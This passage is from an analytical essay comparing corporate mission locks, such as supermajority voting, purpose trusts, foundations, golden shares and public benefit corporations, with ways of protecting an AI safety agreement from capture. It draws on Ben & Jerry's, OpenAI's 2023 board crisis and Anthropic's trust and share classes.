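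ExxonMobil's 71.3% vote would have failed under an 80% rule like Lilly's. A Delaware company can ordinarily move to another state if holders of a simple majority of all shares approve, and its new charter replaces the old one. The move may bypass a supermajority clause that mentions only amendments, so careful drafters also cover mergers and conversions. Tesla's shareholders twice fell short of the two thirds needed to change its voting rules, but the company has since moved its legal home to Texas.

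A move also exposes a company to political changes in its new state. In November 2026 Texas voters replaced all three judges on the appeals court that hears business cases and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the state's business court judges in 2028. Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) contrasts Texas with Delaware, which got 26.6% of its net revenue from corporate fees in its latest fiscal year. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that this dependence commits Delaware not to turn against its corporate customers. Texas has no comparable commitment. But boards and controlling shareholders usually decide where a company is based, and Senate Bill 21 suggests that Delaware's commitment is stronger toward them than toward minority shareholders.

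Kades (2000), in *Freezing the Company Charter*, proposed a "charter freeze", a charter provision under which future changes in state law do not apply to a company unless its owners adopt them. He argued that the law already allowed this. The defense is only partial, because a freeze would not work against mandatory rules, and a legislature that wanted to override it could make more of its rules mandatory.

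### The same three routes around a specification

Absent voters could freeze an AI safety agreement, as they have frozen corporate charters. Suppose 15 parties have one vote each, and an attacker again has an independent 20% chance of winning over each party that votes. The next table compares two thresholds, both counted out of all 15 parties, whether or not they vote.

| Votes needed for an amendment | Chance the attacker can rewrite the specification, if all vote | Chance the attacker can block every correction, if all vote | The same, if three parties are absent |
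|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 12 of 15 (80%) | about 1 in a million | 35% | 93% |

The 80% rule almost eliminates the risk of a hostile rewrite, but it has a serious drawback. If three parties are absent, any one of the other 12 can veto a change. A party could be absent for ordinary reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a disputed election, or because the attacker had paid it to stay away.

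Counting only the votes cast would solve this problem, but if only six parties voted, five could rewrite the specification. The agreement could instead require 80% of the votes cast and the support of at least eight parties. With three parties absent, an attacker would then need to win over three of the remaining 12 to block a correction. The chance of that is about 44%, which is still high, so an 80% rule makes most sense for changes that weaken a safeguard. Corrections that strengthen one could pass more easily, provided the parties can agree on how to tell the two apart.

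A side contract could give an outsider control over amendments without changing the specification or its voting rules. A developer might supply the amending body with computing power on the condition that it propose no change without the developer's consent. Software that counted the votes would not detect such a contract. The governing agreement could require parties to publish every promise that affects a vote and treat any secret promise as void from the start, so that an attacker could not protect one from challenge by hiding it for ten years.

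The layer above the specification includes national law, the software that counts votes, and the verifier. A legislature could order its developers to ignore the specification, or a developer could move its systems to a country outside the agreement. Someone who controlled updates to the verifier could change how it interpreted a clause without editing the clause's text. The parties could copy Kades's charter freeze by naming an exact version of the verifier and treating each update as an amendment. But the 80% rule would then also delay the repair of any security flaw in the verifier.

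## Trusts and foundations that hold a company to its mission

None of the defenses described so far protects a company's purpose from the people who control the company. Founders with extra votes can abandon the mission, and a large enough majority of shareholders can vote it away. A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to prevent this, usually by giving some control to a trust or foundation whose managers cannot keep the profits for themselves.

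Lawyers build mission locks mainly from purpose trusts, foundations, golden shares and public benefit corporations. The strength of each depends on who chooses the next people in charge, who can sue if they neglect the mission, and how the lock can be changed.

### The legal parts

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue a trustee for misusing it. A purpose trust holds property for a purpose instead, such as keeping a clothing company environmentally responsible, so it may have no beneficiary who could sue. Section 3556 of title 12 of Delaware's code allows such trusts even when the purpose is not charitable. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, sets out who can enforce them. The trust document can name an "enforcer", and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody named is willing and able to serve. Anyone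 with more than a general public interest in the purpose can normally ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. But the document can rule this out and give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. An attacker who bribed or frightened that person might leave nobody able to hold the trustees to the purpose.

The purpose of such a trust is hard to change. The Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts* allows a change by written consent or by court order. Written consent normally requires every serving enforcer to agree or state in writing that they do not object. A court can order a change if the purpose becomes unlawful or the trust would otherwise no longer serve any purpose.

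A foundation is a nonprofit with its own charter and no owners. In Denmark and several other European countries, "enterprise foundations" hold controlling stakes in large companies, and their board members often choose their own successors. A public regulator supervises the foundations. Their control is not always permanent. Eldar and Ørberg (2026) report in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that Danish regulators have approved sales of foundation-owned companies. In the United States, a private foundation that keeps more than 20% of a business can face a tax of up to 200% on the excess. One exception requires the foundation to own the whole business and receive all of its net operating income.

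A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, such as a change of purpose or a sale, and need not include any right to profits. A nonprofit called the Guardian Share Company holds one in Cafédirect, a British company that sells fair-trade coffee, tea and cocoa. The nonprofit can veto fundamental changes that would compromise Cafédirect's commitment to ethical sourcing.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. In Delaware, its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects, but the law does not specify how much weight each should get. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, explain why a lawsuit over this balance would probably fail. Directors satisfy the law if they are informed, have no conflict of interest,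 and make a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. Even directors who fail this test will usually owe no damages if the charter shields them. In an unlisted company, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue, and the people the public benefit is meant to help have no right to. The law therefore allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit but gives hardly anyone the power to make them do so.

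| | Who chooses successors | Who can enforce the mission | How the lock can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust document names, or a court | The enforcer, and sometimes the trust's other supporters | Written consent that includes the enforcers, or a court order if the purpose fails |
| Foundation | Often the sitting board members | A public regulator or attorney general | Usually with approval from a regulator or court |
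| Golden share | Whoever controls the holder | The holder | With the holder's consent, if the veto covers the share itself |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, who elect the directors | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A vote of the board and a majority of the shares, unless the charter demands more |

A public benefit corporation is the weakest of these protections, because shareholders can replace the directors and rewrite the purpose. Companies with a serious mission often combine it with one of the others. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation with a purpose trust that elects most of its directors.

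### When the mission depends on profit

Eldar and Ørberg divide companies under nonprofit control into "income-generating" companies, which earn money for the nonprofit to spend on its cause, and "socially oriented" companies, which carry out the mission through their own business. Greyston Bakery in the United States, a socially oriented company, gives work to people other employers turn away by hiring without interviews or background checks. The two kinds of company need different protection because a socially oriented company can make money by neglecting its mission, whereas an income-generating company can serve the mission just by making money.

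The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk belongs to the income-generating group. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the company's directors. Under its charter, the foundation's purposes are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and to support medical research, diabetes work in Danish hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes. When rivals were merging and Novo Nordisk was losing market share in the 1990s and 2000s, the foundation's board insisted on keeping control unless clear evidence showed that a sale would leave the foundation much better off. The company kept developing a GLP-1 drug for diabetes and obesity, although several competitors had abandoned similar projects, and it grew into Europe's largest pharmaceutical company.

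The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, faced a similar choice about its drug company and decided to sell. The company needed money for research, the charity needed steady payments for its grants, and all of the charity's wealth was in one business. It sold its last shares to Glaxo in 1995, invested widely, and is now one of Europe's largest nonprofits. Both charities did well, although one kept its company and the other sold. In each case, the people in charge could, in principle, work out which choice would bring in more money for the cause over time.

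The Hershey Trust supports a school for children in need and controls about 80% of the votes at the Hershey chocolate company. In July 2002, its trustees announced a plan to sell the trust's controlling stake and diversify its investments. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would harm the local community, and obtained a temporary court order against it. The trustees abandoned the plan, and the price fell to $65.00. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates from these price movements that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth.

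That estimate leaves out any harm a sale would have done to the town. But the trust existed to support the school, and as a major shareholder it bore part of the loss. According to *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, published by the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, the attorney general argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable calls his handling of the case outrageous, though it accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way. Milton Hershey himself had considered selling the company more than once. An official with the power to enforce a mission can evidently use that power for a different cause, especially when the official is about to face voters who care about that cause.

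### Do foundations make companies better?

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark perform strongly, as Eldar and Ørberg report, even though economic theory predicts that such companies will do worse than others because nobody in charge gains personally from higher profits. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that a shared purpose can substitute for shareholder control.

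Eldar and Ørberg offer a less flattering explanation. They argue that companies such as Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea maximize cash flow much as their competitors do, rather than being driven by purpose. Nearly all the income-generating companies they studied were stable businesses to begin with. Most sold well-known consumer brands or patented medicines, for which demand holds up in a recession. A foundation that depends on one company for its income has good reason to want a stable one, and may sell a company that becomes too risky, as Wellcome did. Foundation-owned companies could therefore look better than average even if foundations did nothing to improve them.

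Evidence about how long these companies last has the same problem. If a company counts as surviving only while it remains independent, a foundation that refuses every takeover offer will increase the company's measured survival time, whether or not refusing is wise.

A company can also prosper while the foundation that owns it fails to carry out its mission. In a Danish government survey, 64.4% of enterprise foundations made no distributions in 1982, and 78% of the foundations' income that year went into building up their own finances. Denmark tightened the law in 1984, and its regulator now expects foundations to make reasonable distributions. In the United States, a 1969 law led to a similar duty, under which private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year. The results of foundation ownership thus depend partly on regulators, and an AI safety agreement between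 rival governments might have no comparable regulator.

### A company without investors

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, avoids conflict between its mission and its investors by having no outside investors. In 2022, its founder Yvon Chouinard and his family gave all the voting shares to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all the nonvoting shares to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the profits on environmental causes. The trust decides how Patagonia makes its clothes but cannot profit from lowering standards to save money. Bosch, the German engineering group, separates votes from profits in a similar way. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of its equity, and a separate trust has 93% of the votes.

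Nobody at Patagonia can complain that the trust is sacrificing their returns, so its experience is little evidence of how well the arrangement would withstand such complaints. The family still helps guide all three organizations, and the arrangement will face a harder test when people who never knew the founders take over. Few AI developers could copy the structure anyway. Training advanced AI costs far more than donations or a founder's fortune can usually cover, and outside investors normally want some influence in return for their money.

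### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli license

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its progressive politics, was performing poorly by 1999, and its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought it in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to let a partly independent board protect Ben & Jerry's social mission.

The board had 11 seats, of which Unilever filled two. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for such people, who can override investors but do not answer to them. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways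 it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

For two decades, the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever backed down. At other times they considered suing.

The arrangement broke down over Israel, where a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under license since the late 1980s. Activists had pressed the board since about 2014 to end sales in territories that Israel captured in 1967. Israeli law did not let Zinger sell in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board publicly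 disowned that statement.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged Unilever to end the boycott, joined its board, and Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement.

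It is unclear how much of this damage the guardians caused. Unilever's shares fell at about the time it published disappointing financial results, and a Reuters headline linked the chief executive's departure to the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy part of GSK. The pension funds' sales and the lawsuits followed much more directly from the license decision.

In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him what he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, including rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The directors had tried to end his license, but he now owned the local business. They sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The directors sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying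 out that settlement.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors the owner had appointed. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the bylaw changes.

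### Too little, too much

Critics usually fault guardians for doing too little. Guardians have no financial incentive to pursue the mission, while investors, founders and employees with shares press for growth. Eldar and Ørberg add that a company that needs its investors' next payment may follow their wishes even if a nonprofit holds all the votes.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. A mission such as benefiting society is so open-ended that nobody can write a contract rewarding guardians for achieving it, and nobody can dismiss them for pursuing it badly. Guardians may therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their leading example is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but a seller ended up with permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors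 may have misjudged the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

In their court complaints, the directors alleged that Unilever broke its promises. They said that selling in the West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand, which the 2000 agreement had entrusted to them. They called the deal with Zinger an unauthorized transfer that would take away their control of the brand. They also alleged that Unilever spoke for Ben & Jerry's over their objections, stopped paying them, blocked social media posts and threatened to sue them personally. Unilever denied the claims in the 2024 lawsuit. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably when it rejected two groups that Mittal chose to receive donations.

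Fried and Reiter think the directors went beyond their mandate. The company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan", the priorities listed in 2000 covered issues such as sustainability and milk hormones, and Ben & Jerry's had promised at the time to help Unilever gain the right to do business in Israel. But the agreement gave the board an explicit say over licensing, and the first lawsuit settled before a court decided whether Unilever was entitled to bypass the board. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

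The episode is stronger evidence that guardians can harm investors than that they defeat their own mission. If Unilever had been unable to transfer the business to Zinger, his license would have expired, as the directors wanted. Their mission failed partly because Unilever got around their veto, which is closer to the old worry that guardians are too weak. The directors also won money in the settlement for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter's broader case rests on only three companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

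### A keeper of the specification

An AI safety agreement could give an independent body the power to veto amendments to the specification but not to propose or adopt them. This would resemble Cafédirect's golden share. An attacker who captured only that body could block changes but not loosen the rules.

Suppose again that 12 parties have one vote each, an amendment needs seven votes, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of winning over each party. The keeper has five members, any three of whom can veto an amendment, and the attacker has the same chance of winning over each member.

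| Rule | Chance that the attacker can rewrite the specification | Chance that the attacker can block every correction |
|---|---|---|
| No keeper | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Keeper with a veto | 0.02% | 7.6% |
| Keeper with a veto that ten parties can override | 0.02% | 4.4% |

The keeper makes a hostile rewrite about 17 times less likely but a blocked correction four times more likely. Letting ten of the 12 parties override the keeper's veto removes more than half of the added risk of a blocked correction and barely changes the risk of a hostile rewrite. These figures assume that the keeper's members are independent of the parties. If the parties appointed them, an attacker who had won over seven parties might also control the keeper.

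A keeper could do too little if it depended on the parties for money. Unilever cut off about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 2025, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. The parties could avoid this by paying for the keeper's work many years in advance. They should also put the terms and qualifications of the keeper's members in the founding agreement and protect them as strongly as the veto. Magnum was able to remove Ben & Jerry's chair by changing a bylaw. More than one party should be able to go to court if the keeper neglects its duty, so that an attacker cannot prevent enforcement by winning over just one of them.

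The agreement could prevent the keeper from overreaching by limiting the keeper's veto to amendments that weaken a listed safeguard, and by requiring the keeper to name the safeguard and explain how the amendment would weaken it. Outsiders could check such a claim far more easily than a claim about a brand's "integrity". Disputes would remain over amendments that strengthen one safeguard and weaken another.

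The agreement also has to specify what happens after a veto. Zinger's license had an expiry date, so Ben & Jerry's directors could end it by refusing to renew it. If a specification lapsed every five years unless the parties renewed it, a keeper with a veto over renewal could likewise abolish it without proposing anything. The current text should therefore stay in force whenever the keeper vetoes a change.

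## OpenAI and Anthropic: mission guardians under commercial pressure

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both given guardians power over their boards, OpenAI through a nonprofit and Anthropic through a purpose trust. Far more money is at stake than at Ben & Jerry's. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 stock market listing and a private share sale alongside it (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

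### Four days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was about as secure as guardians can be. The nonprofit controlled the commercial company, its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied the computing power but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

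The directors lost because the staff could leave, not because anyone had outvoted them or found a flaw in their authority. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). If they had gone, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. Resigning alone would have been a real risk for an employee, but signing the letter carried very little, because hundreds of colleagues had signed too and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

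A poison pill or a staggered board would not have helped, because the pressure did not come through purchases of shares or votes. The directors also weakened their position by never explaining in detail what Altman had done, which left employees and investors with little reason to accept the decision.

Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune says safety concerns reportedly played a part, but Stokel-Walker writes that an independent review found the cause was a breakdown in trust. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how a board would fare if it stopped a dangerous release and explained why, but much better evidence that guardians need the cooperation of people they cannot force to stay.

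### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the equity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had both reviewed the plan, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their not opposing it. Stokel-Walker describes two of the main terms in the memorandum with California:

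- The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can require changes to safety procedures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The terms also require the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two.

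The foundation's power over appointments is roughly what the nonprofit already had in 2023, when it was not enough. The committee's veto is more promising because it is narrower. Employees who would leave to save a leader they admire might put up with a delayed product, particularly if the committee could name the risk it was worried about. The attorneys general also matter because they can go to court without the goodwill of OpenAI's staff, but they can have motives of their own, as the Hershey case showed.

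Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, which weakens the foundation as a guardian of the mission. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says that so much overlap makes it hard for directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a partial exception because he serves only on the foundation's board. So is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

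An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee intervenes. This veto works only if the committee's members learn about a problem in time and are willing to act. If each release instead required the committee's consent, a model could not be released when the committee did nothing.

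### Anthropic's trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 and called it an experiment. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow as the company reached certain dates and funding milestones, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said it was going slowly so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult. At the same time, it created a board seat for its newer investors.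 The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, but that right doesn't let it veto them, so trustees who dislike a plan have to act through the directors they choose.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps investors out of the selection, but it does little to slow someone who has already won over three of the five. Those three could decline to renew the other two when their terms ended and control the whole trust within about a year. Overlapping multiyear terms would protect a dissenting minority for longer.

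The trustees have changed quickly. By late October 2026, only one of the original five remained, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced that January, was no longer listed as a trustee.

The 2023 design offered three ways to change the trust:

1. The trustees and Anthropic's board agree on the change.
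2. The trustees and the other stockholders agree on it.
3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders approves it, whether or not the trustees agree.

Anthropic expected to use the first two for most adjustments. The third is a failsafe, and the majority it requires rises as the trust gains seats on the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees. It justifies the rising threshold by arguing that experience will accumulate and that commitment will matter more as the technology grows more powerful. Anthropic did not disclose the thresholds in its announcement.

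This is the reverse of a sunset clause, since the protection gets stronger with age. The same schedule would suit a safety specification, which should also be easiest to correct early on. But because the guardians become harder to remove each year, anyone who wants to remove them has a reason to act early, before anyone has seen them at work.

### Five classes of stock

Before its listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus that it filed on October 26, describes five classes:

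| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
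| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The founders have a majority in the general vote, which elects the other three, and issuing more stock cannot dilute their 50.1%.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote their single share, so any four of them can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once only two founders remain.

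The founders' financial stake is small by comparison. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million Class A shares, and that the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit made up about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore owned roughly 10% in total. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and just over half of the general vote. Such a small stake would be a warning sign in an ordinary dual-class company, but it may be an advantage for a mission lock, since founders who own less also gain less by cutting corners on safety. The pledge reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, because even 2% of a company worth well over a trillion dollars is a great deal of money.

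The structure looks very strong against an ordinary hostile bidder. Someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. When the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Even then, a bidder could win only three of the seven seats as long as the trust kept its stock.

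Public benefit status also gives the directors a reason to resist a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer just because they distrusted him. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than the price. But the article's experts also say that this latitude lets Anthropic choose its own measure of whether it is benefiting society.

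Suppliers can have influence without votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares without ordinary votes. Zinner notes that suppliers also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. The company has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that was due within a year. There is no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to influence a safety decision, but Microsoft had influence at OpenAI in 2023 even though it had no vote.

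### The seat that employees can decide

The trust has only limited control over one of the four board seats that make up its majority. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on the preliminary prospectus, calls this a "designated" seat. When the trust chooses a director for it, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote.

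The trust can freely fill three of the seven board seats and the founders can fill three, so if the two sides disagree, whoever fills the seventh seat controls the board. The founders also have influence over whether the employees get to vote, because Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee. KSL explains that Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent but exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

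Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The designated seat is at least one way they could keep the trust from controlling the board.

The employee vote protects against a captured trust. Suppose an attacker has an independent 20% chance of winning over each of five trustees, and three trustees are enough to choose directors. The attacker would have about a 5.8% chance of controlling the trust. Without the employee vote, control of the trust would be enough to control the board. With it, the attacker also needs the nominating committee to stay silent or the employees to agree. But founders can use the same procedure to resist honest trustees who want to change the company's course, because it delays whoever controls the trust.

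An empty seat can have the same effect. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and in late October the trust still had a vacant seat to fill. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the listing. An amending body for a safety specification would need a rule for vacancies, such as a deadline after which a named substitute takes the seat.

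### Amoral drift

Giving employees the deciding vote is risky if their interests lie with the investors. In 2017, economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the process by which a company loses its scruples. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a company with scruples and run it purely for profit. Each small shareholder knows their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they take the higher price, even if most would have preferred the company to keep its scruples.

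*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) applied the idea to AI companies. AI developers depend on a small number of highly skilled people and pay them largely in shares. An employee with $2 million in stock loses $200,000 if a delayed release lowers the share price by 10%. Employees may believe in the mission and still pressure its guardians when it threatens their wealth. They also have more leverage than most investors because they can take the company's expertise with them if they leave.

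OpenAI's crisis fits this account but can't confirm it. Employees had money at stake, but they may also have trusted Altman, distrusted a board that would not explain itself, or feared for their colleagues' jobs. The letter that hundreds of them signed is not enough evidence to tell these motives apart.

Hart and Zingales's reasoning also suggests that a vote may be safer than an exit threat. An employee who takes a job elsewhere benefits personally, whatever the others do. In a secret ballot, one vote among thousands almost never changes the share price, so an employee can vote for the mission and expect to lose virtually no money by it. Anthropic's employee vote might therefore reflect more of the staff's concern for safety than a threat to resign would. However, employees who lost the vote could still threaten to resign, or actually leave.

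Keeping people who are paid in a developer's shares off the body that amends a safety specification would help, but the body would still need engineers to run the verifier and explain its results. If nearly all of those engineers worked for the developers, the developers could win a dispute by withdrawing them, much as OpenAI's staff won theirs by threatening to leave. The parties could reduce this risk by paying for their own technical staff.

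### The dispute over the failsafe

Fried and Reiter warn that guardians can do too much, but think a failsafe makes them workable. A large supermajority of stockholders is hard to assemble over an ordinary disagreement, but may be possible when the guardians have clearly gone wrong. Investors who know they have this protection should also be more willing to fund a company with guardians.

Critics see the same clause as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. AI Lab Watch, a website that scrutinizes AI developers, argued that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It also complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. On this view, the failsafe constrains trustees even if it is never used. Because they know stockholders can remove their powers, trustees will avoid the decisions most likely to provoke stockholders,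 even though the trust exists to make those decisions.

The answer depends on facts that Anthropic kept private for years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2026 that the trust's governing terms were still undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz also published as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). According to loops, the charter then contained no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. If the failsafe still existed, it had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

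It is not established how the trust can be amended or ended now that the company is listed. According to KSL, the preliminary prospectus provides for the possibility that Class T stock will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility". It also says that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. Neither point settles whether stockholders can still override the trustees, or how many it would take.

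The question matters more now that the founders have 50.1% of the general votes. If the failsafe survived and counts general votes, including theirs, the founders would need the share of the public's vote shown in the next table to override the trust.

| Majority required | Class A votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 85% | 70% |

Outside investors could not use such a failsafe without the founders, because they have only 49.9% of the vote between them. The founders, however, could use it to remove the trustees with some investors' help, even though it was meant to protect investors from the trustees. If the failsafe counted shares by economic ownership instead, Amazon and Google, with 28% between them, could block any vote that required a majority of 75% or more. Who gets to vote therefore matters as much as the percentage required,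 and a later change to the share classes can alter the result without changing the failsafe's text.

OpenAI's experience gives some support to Fried and Reiter. Its 2023 board faced no formal failsafe, yet opponents overrode it in four days, without any supermajority rule, notice period or duty to give reasons. Unilever likewise bypassed Ben & Jerry's directors. If sufficiently determined opponents will override guardians anyway, a published procedure with a high threshold is better than a staff exodus or a side deal.

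But the power to override the guardians need not belong to stockholders, who have the most to gain from weakening a costly safety rule. At Anthropic, the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, now have most of the votes. A safety agreement could instead require developers to get the support of governments or other members that do not profit from AI sales before removing the guardians. It should also fix the list of eligible voters and publish the threshold for an override, because outsiders cannot judge the guardians' power if the threshold is secret.

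### Two safety policies rewritten from within

Both companies have loosened important parts of their own safety rules, although neither has lost a takeover battle and Anthropic's mission guardians gained seats on schedule.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. From 2023, it committed Anthropic to withhold models above certain capability levels until matching safeguards were ready, even if this meant pausing. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer includes that commitment in its original form. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

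Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable states. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as taking a similar position, that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

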